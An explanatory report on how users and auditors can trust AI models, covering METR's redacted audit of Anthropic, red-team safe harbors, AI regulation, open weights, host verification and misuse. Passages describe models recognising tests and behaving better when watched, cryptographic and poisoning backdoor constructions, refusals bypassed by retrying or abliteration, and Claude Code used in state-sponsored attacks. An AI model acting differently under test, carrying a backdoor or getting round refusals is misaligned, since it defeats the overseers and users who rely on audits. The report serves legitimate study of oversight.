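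Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report says that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

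METR could also compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and Brinsa (2026) describes the difference in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

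In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was true but gave readers a false sense of how far the models were from that threshold, and no test of Claude's answers could have shown this.

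This work resembles AAL-2 in its length, interviews and documents. But it mainly addressed one question, and METR's access was limited, so it falls short of a full AAL-2 audit of the company.

### Who controls access and publication

Anthropic widened METR's access while the assessment was still under way. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team now had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. It says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the METR team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic can't veto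 METR's conclusions, although it can still require redactions.

The pseudonymous blogger Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw.

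Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its findings. METR then publicly disagreed with how Anthropic had presented its results, so friendship did not stop METR from criticizing the company. But Gyges is right that METR lacks a regulator's power, because Anthropic could still end the arrangement, while a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Readers also can't judge how far the redacted evidence supports METR's figures.

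When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's report. Brundage and colleagues say that developers and evaluators usually set such terms in confidential contracts, so readers often can't tell whether a company softened a finding or blocked a report. They propose that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors do.

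### Whether the audited model is the one people use

An auditor may test one version of a model while customers use another. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for one form of this problem, in which a company runs many models at once, including internal ones and special versions for particular customers. An audit of the best-behaved model may not apply to the rest. For example, an auditor who tested Claude Fable 5's safeguards would learn little about Mythos 5, which has fewer.

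If the provider changes settings after the audit, such as by loosening a filter, the report can also become out of date. Evaluators have even found providers switching to quantized or weaker models during a test, without notice, when their servers were busy.

At AAL-2, auditors would check whether customers get the model that was tested by comparing the statistical signatures of the two. Outside tests of APIs work in a similar way, but an auditor could get word probabilities that customers can't see. An attestable audit, in which a secure chip links the test score to the weights it later serves, would give stronger evidence. Both methods need some help from the company. Ansari finds that the readiness of the methods for governing models in use depends on the cooperation of the company running the model, and that none is adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

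### When the model recognizes the test

A model's behavior can make an audit misleading even if the company is honest. Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of safety tests, and some can detect when a scenario looks artificial. If a model behaves better when a scenario looks like a test, good audit results won't predict how it behaves with customers.

Apollo Research, which looks for deceptive behavior in models, received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 less than two weeks before Anthropic released the model in February 2026. Apollo found no glaring misbehavior, but the model said it was in a test so often that Apollo thought the results proved little. Designing better experiments would have taken too long, so Apollo gave no formal assessment. Anthropic explained this in the model's system card. Otherwise, readers might have taken the lack of an assessment as approval.

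White-box access can partly help auditors test models that recognize when they are being tested. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for the internal patterns that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced when it recognized a test, and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. An outside auditor with only an API can't do this and has to make the scenarios more realistic instead. The white-box method depends on finding the right patterns, and suppressing them may change other behavior.

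### Safe harbor for outside researchers

Companies invite only a few evaluators, so other researchers have to work through ordinary accounts, and a company's terms may forbid the tests they want to run. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot will explain how to make a bomb has to ask it, which looks the same as misuse. In late 2023, Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he got its image generator to produce near-copies of film stills.

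In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies make two promises to researchers who act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Companies would promise not to sue these researchers (a legal safe harbor) or suspend their accounts for doing the research (a technical safe harbor). A university or nonprofit could vouch for researchers in advance, or an independent reviewer could hear appeals, so that a company couldn't protect only the researchers it liked. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

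A criminal can also claim to be doing research, and a company that had to leave every such account open would have trouble stopping real attacks. Vouching for researchers in advance reduces that risk, but it adds some paperwork and gives less protection to people like Southen who come across a problem by accident.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, company programs that accept reports of every kind of flaw, and a center that passes reports on to other affected developers. The center would be useful because an attack that works on one chatbot often works on its competitors, whose engineers may otherwise not hear about it for months.

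Companies have mostly responded with narrower programs. Several had already promised not to sue people who reported ordinary security bugs, such as a way into other users' accounts, but those promises didn't clearly cover tests of a model's behavior. In June 2026, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne for reporting ways around Fable 5's hacking safeguards. A researcher who finds that the model discriminates against some tenants would have to report it another way. Brundage and colleagues also support safe harbors, but only for researchers who follow established good practice. They note that special access can't replace safe harbors, because a tester whose account is already marked as safe can't learn how the company catches suspicious ones.

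### What the EU, California and New York require

The EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and California and New York have laws on the most advanced models (SB 53 and the RAISE Act). Only the EU code asks developers to bring in outside evaluators.

| | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment | Qualified independent evaluators test the riskiest models, with exceptions | No duty to have one; developers must disclose how far outside evaluators took part | Much the same as SB 53 |
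| Force | Voluntary, but a recognized way to show compliance with the AI Act | Binding | Binding |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Status in December 2026 | Published in July 2025; the EU has been able to enforce the underlying duties since August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Signed in December 2025; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

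The EU code has two main exceptions to its requirement that developers bring in outside evaluators. One applies if the new model is similar enough to a model already shown to be safe, and the other if the developer has searched properly and found nobody qualified. The second exception could apply often, because there are few qualified evaluators.

After release, developers that signed the code must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model, its written reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. The developers also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These protections are close to the safe harbor that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but they cover only evaluators the developer has accepted.

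OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains these rules, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the AI Act, which lets the EU's AI Office evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so.

Under SB 53, a developer could truthfully report that no outsider had tested its model. In 2024, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, that would have required yearly third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Disclosure still has some effect, because a company that would otherwise have to report that nobody outside had checked its model may prefer to have it checked.

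The laws also cover different risks. Brundage and colleagues find that the EU code fully covers deliberate misuse, unintended behavior and information security, and partly covers social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The two state laws fully cover only information security, partly cover misuse and unintended behavior, and leave out social harms. None of the three would give the charity an audit of how accurately a model describes housing law.

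### Amodei's proposals and regulatory capture

In June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for mandatory testing as well as disclosure, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The tests would cover risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's accompanying framework would require each developer to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to it. A system for rating and assigning evaluators would stop companies from choosing a lenient one.

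In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to hosting evaluators with ongoing, employee-like access. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and study both its training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes turning this into law. Its outline has five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. The evaluators matter for the last two because competitors are unlikely to slow down unless they can confirm that the others have too.

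David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, as Axios reported in December in *AI leaders beg*. A leading company may welcome costly rules that it can afford and smaller rivals can't. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) had objected to Amodei's September essay for a different reason. He agreed that competition makes AI more dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, especially as Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

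The cost argument is weak if the rules apply only to the most advanced models, because a company that can afford to train one can easily afford a million-dollar audit. The charge is stronger when applied to who chooses the auditors and writes the tests. If Anthropic picks METR, hosts it and redacts its reports, and Congress then copies the arrangement into law, Anthropic will have designed its own supervision. Having a public body assign the auditors, as Anthropic's June framework suggests, would answer much of that charge.

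Governments could also do the audits themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argues that because there are only about five leading developers, a government-run program could be set up faster than a new private auditing industry. It also warns about a proposal for compulsory CAISI testing under which CAISI couldn't block a release and developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline, so an understaffed agency wouldn't delay any releases. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists and because they don't want one institution to hold all the power over AI oversight. They base their proposal on the US board that inspects financial auditors and can bar bad ones.

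### Access and leaks

Giving more people access to a model's weights or training methods increases the risk of a leak. A thief with the weights could run the model without its filters, and a competitor with the training methods could save months of work. Export controls may also bar foreign auditors from seeing some information, as they barred Anthropic's foreign employees from Fable 5 in June.

Casper and colleagues describe ways to give auditors deep access to a model without handing over its weights. An auditor could develop test programs on a mock version of the model, then send them to the company's servers and get back only the results. The interface has to limit those results, because some numbers that seem harmless, such as weights multiplied by the internal values that feed into them, may allow someone to reconstruct the weights. Brundage and colleagues mention a trial by the nonprofit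 OpenMined with Anthropic and the UK institute that used secure chips to protect both the model and the tests, though only on small systems that the public doesn't use.

For white-box work that needs more freedom, auditors can go to the company's offices and use its machines. The International Atomic Energy Agency does this at nuclear sites, with more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries. Contracts and professional penalties can discourage auditors from leaking what they learn. Casper and colleagues also point out that a company's own employees may be the bigger leak risk, because competitors regularly try to hire them.

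These precautions make a blanket refusal hard to justify. A company that trusts thousands of employees with its secrets can probably trust six auditors working on company laptops. Giving hundreds of academics the same access would be much riskier, so most of them will have to rely on black-box access and a safe harbor.

Even when an auditor works securely on the company's premises, what the auditor may publish is a separate question. Anthropic's redactions kept information from competitors, but also from customers and lawmakers. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to a regulator, and a redacted version to the public. Someone outside both the company and the auditor could then check whether the redacted evidence supports the published conclusion.

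## What publishing the weights solves and leaves open

An auditor sees a closed model's weights only if the developer allows it. If the developer publishes them, anyone can examine the model, and anyone with enough computing power can run it. How much this helps with the four things users take on trust depends on whose machine runs the model and on what else the developer publishes.

| | Open weights on your own machine | Open weights on a host's machine | Fully open model on your own machine |
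|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | Nobody can switch off your copy | The host can stop, but another may offer the same model | Nobody can switch off your copy |
| Identity | You can check the file's hash | You can only test the answers, though you have reference weights to compare them with | You can check the file's hash |
| Provenance | You rely on the developer's word | You rely on the developer's word | You can search the published data |
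| Correctness | You still have to check answers, but old test results stay valid | You still have to check answers, and test again when the host changes something | You still have to check answers, but can look for their likely sources |

### Running your own copy

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* says one benefit of open models is that providers "can't change or deprecate" them. If the housing charity had been running a downloaded model in June 2026, the order that took Claude Fable 5 offline would not have affected it. A sample of answers that an adviser had checked would also remain good evidence as long as the charity kept the same model file and settings.

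But a model that never changes will not reflect new laws. If Parliament changed the notice period, the charity would have to give the model the new text with each question or switch to a newer model.

A hash can confirm that the charity has the right file, but the charity would still have to set the model up properly. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US testing center CAISI downloaded the weights of the Chinese company's open model and ran them on its own servers, because a host's API might have given different results. It used the 8-bit version, which Z.ai seems to serve, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published test scores to rule out a configuration error. When CAISI left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends for math, the scores were 5% to 10% lower.

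Someone who runs a model can also read its full reasoning and every instruction it received. This makes mistakes easier to find but doesn't prevent them.

### The cost of running a large model

The best open models are too big for most organizations to run. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Even at 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1.4 terabytes. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips has about 1.1 terabytes of fast memory, so the charity would need two servers. Renting the 16 chips at $3 an hour each would cost about $420,000 a year, regardless of how many questions tenants asked.

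A host can spread that cost over thousands of customers. AISI estimated that a test run of 100 million tokens cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. At those rates, the charity would pay less than $20 a month for 10,000 questions of 4,000 tokens each with either open model. It might pay more per token for a chatbot than AISI did for its long automated runs, but renting two servers would still cost far more.

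The charity could instead run a small model. At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes and fits on one good gaming card. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 estimate that models of this kind trail the best models by a year or less.

Many customers use a hosting company to run open models. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that one host, Fireworks, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March.

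### Differences between hosts

A customer who uses a model through a hosting company can't check the hash of the file on the host's servers, so the customer again can't confirm which model is answering. Outside tests that compare the host's answers with those from the published weights can help, and they have already shown that some hosts' answers differ from the original model's.

The testing company Artificial Analysis compared hosts of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the model scored about 93% on most hosts, but 80% on Microsoft's Azure and about 37% on a service called CompactifAI. A Microsoft engineer explained that Azure had been running old software that ignored the customer's choice of reasoning effort and always used the medium setting. Azure had the right weights, so a hash of them would not have revealed the problem.

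Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes similar problems with the company's Kimi models. Users kept reporting strange benchmark scores. Many of these came from the wrong settings for choosing the next word, so Moonshot fixed those settings in its own API. It then noticed a stark difference on one benchmark between its official API and another company's. It tested more hosts and found such differences were widespread.

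Moonshot's early checks focused on tool calls, the requests a model makes to other software. A model acting as an agent may make dozens in a row. If 99% of its calls are correct, it makes 50 without an error about 60% of the time. At 95%, that falls to about 8%. SourcePulse's *K2-Vendor-Verifier by MoonshotAI* describes how Moonshot's tool sent each host 4,000 tool-call requests and compared the responses with those of the official API.

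Moonshot released a broader set of checks with Kimi K2.6:

1. A preliminary test confirms that the host applies the required settings.
2. A five-minute test of reading text in images catches basic faults in image handling.
3. A harder set of questions about images checks how the host prepares them for the model.
4. AIME 2025 requires long answers, which can expose damage from quantization that short tests miss.
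5. A tool-call test measures whether the model calls tools at the right times and in the right format.
6. A programming test has the model work as an agent on real software. Moonshot hasn't published this one.

Running all the tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot also gives hosts early access to new models and says it will publish a leaderboard of the hosts' results. It competes with these hosts, so it benefits when they look unreliable, but anyone can rerun the published tests. The tests are better at finding honest mistakes than cheating, because they use famous questions that a host could easily recognize.

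Some hosts may well be cheating. In *Kimi vendor verifier*, a Hacker News discussion, the operator of an AI gateway wrote that the gateway had dropped all third-party hosts because some were "obviously lying about their quantization," but gave no measurements.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

An open model can also reach customers inside a closed product under another name. Cursor, a coding-tool company, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without mentioning that it had built the model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

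According to *Cursor Composer 2 Review* (2026), a developer noticed the base model's name in Cursor's API configuration, in the model identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who had examined the model.

Cursor then confirmed it. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* reports that Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said the base accounted for about a quarter of the computing power used to make the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Outsiders couldn't check that figure. In a 20 March statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said Cursor was using Kimi through Fireworks under an authorized commercial partnership.

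So Cursor had permission to use Kimi, and the complaint was about disclosure. Kimi K2.5's license requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name prominently, though Cursor's deal may have had other terms. A customer with a policy on Chinese models would have needed to know where Cursor's model came from. Cursor could easily have given its model a less revealing identifier. That model's successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi K2.5, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

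### Fully open models

Kimi K2.5's own origins are only partly public. The Decoder's *OLMo 3 debuts as the first fully open "thinking" model* notes that most models called open source come with their weights but not their data or training process. Two exceptions are Olmo, from the nonprofit institute Ai2, and Apertus, from the Swiss universities ETH Zurich and EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre.

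| | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 and 3.1 | Apertus 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | July 2026 | November and December 2025 | July 2026 |
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | Yes, for every stage | Yes |
| Training code | Key parts of the infrastructure | Yes | Yes, with full training recipes |
| Checkpoints saved during training | No | Yes | Yes, for the first version |
| Technical report | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the first version |

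Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, by a member of the Olmo team, adds training logs to the list. Ai2 later published Olmo-core 3, training code for larger models, in October 2026.

Public data make tools like OLMoTrace possible and let outsiders repeat part of the training to check Ai2's account, but repeating it is expensive. Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025) states that one of the two 3.1 models took an extra 21 days of training on 224 GPUs. That is about 113,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $340,000 at $3 per GPU-hour.

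Fully open models are much weaker than the best closed ones. Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of Apertus, says in the CSCS (2026) announcement that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies". The Swiss canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a Basel news site uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people have downloaded Apertus more than four million times, but that it still has weaknesses on key tasks.

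#### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. For a system to qualify, its developer must let anyone use, study, modify and share it for any purpose. The developer must also publish the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and what the definition calls "data information".

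Data information must be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the training data, including any it can't share, and explain how it obtained and filtered the data. It must also list the data that others can download or buy. But it doesn't have to publish the training data.

The Open Source Initiative argued that developers often can't lawfully publish everything they train on. A hospital may be allowed to train a model on patient records but not to release them. Copyright law also varies between countries, so a developer might be allowed to train on a text in one but not to redistribute it in another.

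Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that defends free software, objected that without the data, the public can't repeat the process a developer used to build the system. Meta found the definition too strict. It calls its Llama models open source, but they don't qualify, partly because their license restricts some uses.

Kuhn has the better argument when it comes to checking a model. A description might reveal that the data include "housing advice websites", but the charity couldn't search it for its own guides, and a security researcher couldn't search it for poisoned pages. But if the definition required developers to publish the data, the hospital's model could never qualify, however much else the hospital published. It is simpler to let the definition cover the legal freedoms and to ask separately whether the data are public.

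### Hidden behavior in published weights

Even with the weights and the data, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer has hidden a backdoor in a model. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for certain models, under standard cryptographic assumptions, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

The simpler construction works on any classifier and uses a digital signature. Suppose a bank hires a company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. An application contains details that barely affect the decision, such as the cents in each amount. The company adds a hidden step that checks whether those details form a valid signature on the rest of the application. If they do, the model approves the loan.

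A company could hide a step in its model that approves any application containing a valid digital signature. Only the company has the signing key, so it can add a signature by making tiny changes to the application. Someone testing the model without the key would almost never produce a valid signature by chance, so the model would appear to behave normally. The proof that testing won't reveal the hidden step assumes that nobody can forge the signatures and that testers see only the model's inputs and outputs. A person with the weights might notice the step.

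The stronger construction hides the backdoor even from someone with the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of model whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company follows the agreed training method on the agreed data, but draws those numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. An inspector could distinguish them from ordinary random numbers only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard for any computer.

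The white-box proof doesn't cover today's language models, which train all their layers. The attack also depends on controlling the randomness. Requiring the developer to use a random seed it couldn't choose, as in the training transcripts proposed by Choi and colleagues, would prevent it from planting this backdoor in the same way.

Detection has improved for other kinds of backdoor. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained backdoors into models and found that a simple classifier applied to the models' internal activations could predict almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave. In February 2026, Microsoft researchers presented a scanner for open-weights models that relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorize and repeat their poisoned training examples. These methods work on the backdoors researchers have tried, but a backdoor designed to evade them might still go undetected.

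Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more general result about attackers who can only poison the training data. Such an attacker teaches the model a rule for recognizing triggers by giving it labeled examples. Let S be those examples, Train the training procedure, and B a check of whether the backdoor fires on an input x. Then

h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

is itself a program that has learned the rule. A defender with as many labeled examples can therefore run the same training and recover the rule about as accurately as the attacker installed it. If the rule is too hard for a defender to learn this way, the attacker's model can't learn it either.

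Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the reconstruction both succeeded when the secret was a single position in the text, but neither did better than chance when the secret made the rule as hard as a known cryptographic problem.

The result is good news for defending against strangers who plant web pages, but it has two large limits. The defender needs examples of triggers, which may be available only after an attack. The result also doesn't cover a developer who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or manipulates the randomness, and Kaneko notes that other researchers have already built backdoors both ways. Publishing the weights lets more people look for a backdoor, but a scan that finds nothing doesn't prove that there is none.

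### The case against publishing weights

Both inspectors and criminals can download published weights. AISI warns that a developer who publishes the weights permanently loses the ability to monitor use, ban users or recall the model. People can also remove the model's trained refusals through further training or a technique called abliteration.

Some recent open models need little of this. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved turning software flaws into working attacks, and it never refused, but it refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models CAISI tested. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

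A test reported by Epoch AI in October 2026 shows what an attacker might do with such a model. Mozilla publishes fixes to Firefox's code before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out the flaws and build one-click attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Researchers ran this test, but a criminal could download the same model, and Z.ai couldn't stop them.

Supporters of open weights reply that defenders need capable models too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls that overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics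 in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

Attackers also misuse closed models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organizations. Anthropic's safeguards didn't prevent the attacks, but because the company ran the model, it could see what the group was doing and ban its accounts.

Developers can also leave dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and AISI filtered a model's training data to remove text useful for making biological weapons. The filtering did little harm to the model's other abilities, and the model resisted 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it the missing knowledge. It could still use the information if someone supplied it in the prompt, for example through a search engine. The method is less suited to preventing hacking, because attacking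 software takes many of the same skills as writing and repairing it.

The danger of releasing a model's weights depends on what attackers can already get. A model no better than last year's gives them very little. But if a model is much better at hacking than anything else available, releasing it could give every criminal access to it at once, and the developer couldn't take it back. Governments haven't settled how to handle such a release. The Next Web reported in August that the White House's new voluntary reviews of certain advanced models for hacking risks did not appear to cover open models.

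### The gap between open and closed models

AISI treats the gap between a closed model's release and the release of an open equivalent as time for defenders to prepare. Several groups have measured this gap.

| Source | What it compares | Open model | Time behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | A general index | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, December 2026 | The same index, US open models only | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
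| Epoch AI, May 2026 | A general index | The best since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached an open model's score. On 3 December, the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro had a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. Developers may have had private models at these levels earlier, so open models are probably further behind the strongest models in existence.

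Public benchmarks can also understate the gap. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, a well-known set of science questions, slightly above Claude Opus 4.8's 90.9%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. Contamination may explain part of the difference between the two results, though the tests also measure different skills.

For many customers, control over a model matters more than getting new capabilities a few months sooner. A charity that needs a model to read statutes accurately could use an open one, even if closed models were better at mathematics. A company that looks for flaws in software has more reason to pay for the most capable model.

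### Licenses and export controls

Developers that publish a model's weights can still keep their next model closed. Meta built its reputation in AI on the downloadable Llama models, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through an API. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only through an API. A company that built its product on an open model can keep running the old version but has no right to an open successor.

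Licenses can restrict the models that developers publish. The Apache 2.0 license on Apertus allows commercial use and can't be withdrawn from people who follow its terms. Llama's license requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. A license can't switch off a downloaded model, but the threat of a lawsuit may stop a company that wants to use it openly.

Governments could further reduce the supply of open models. Many of the strongest are Chinese, and China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying models abroad if they contain restricted technology. The draft exempts access through APIs, websites and apps, along with any technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Open-source exports would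 get simplified licensing, and most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) gives two examples of what the draft would ban outright: the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and AI agents that serve national defense, key infrastructure or core government work.

Weights that are already public appear to be safe under these rules. A new model's weights aren't public until its developer releases them, so that release might need a license if the model contains restricted technology. The developer could still sell foreigners access to the same model through an API. The draft could therefore push Chinese companies toward API access, which they or their government can cut off. The effect will depend on which technologies the final list restricts and how easily the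 ministry grants licenses. The public consultation closed on 15 November. Until final rules take effect, exporters have to register certain transfers.

The United States may also restrict Chinese open models. In July, the Trivium China Podcast described Washington as moving to limit their spread in the country.

### Delayed release and research access

A developer can offer a model only through its own service at first and publish the weights later. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own service in July 2026 and promised to publish the weights about ten days later. Demand had already exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, so letting others host the model also had a commercial advantage.

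Ten days is too short to learn much about misuse. A delay of a year would give the developer time to see how people abuse the hosted version, and give software companies time to repair the flaws the model can find in their products. It would also protect most of the model's commercial value, since the developer would usually have replaced it by then. xAI published the weights of Grok 2 in August 2025, about a year after launch. But a model's weights might still be dangerous after a year, and a developer can break a promise to publish them.

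Publishing the weights of old models would have let researchers keep using Codex without asking OpenAI for access, but it would not help a customer who loses access to a current model.

Researchers who study how a model works could also use it on someone else's machines. The National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Northeastern University, offers this for large open models. Researchers write code that reads or changes a model's internal values, send it to shared servers and get back the results, without having to own the expensive chips these models run on.

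A closed developer could offer a similar service without publishing its weights. Researchers could then look for signs that a model recognizes tests or hides information. The developer would have to guard against leaks, as it does with auditors. It could still end the service at any time. Researchers would also need evidence, such as a hardware attestation, that the model they studied was the one customers use.
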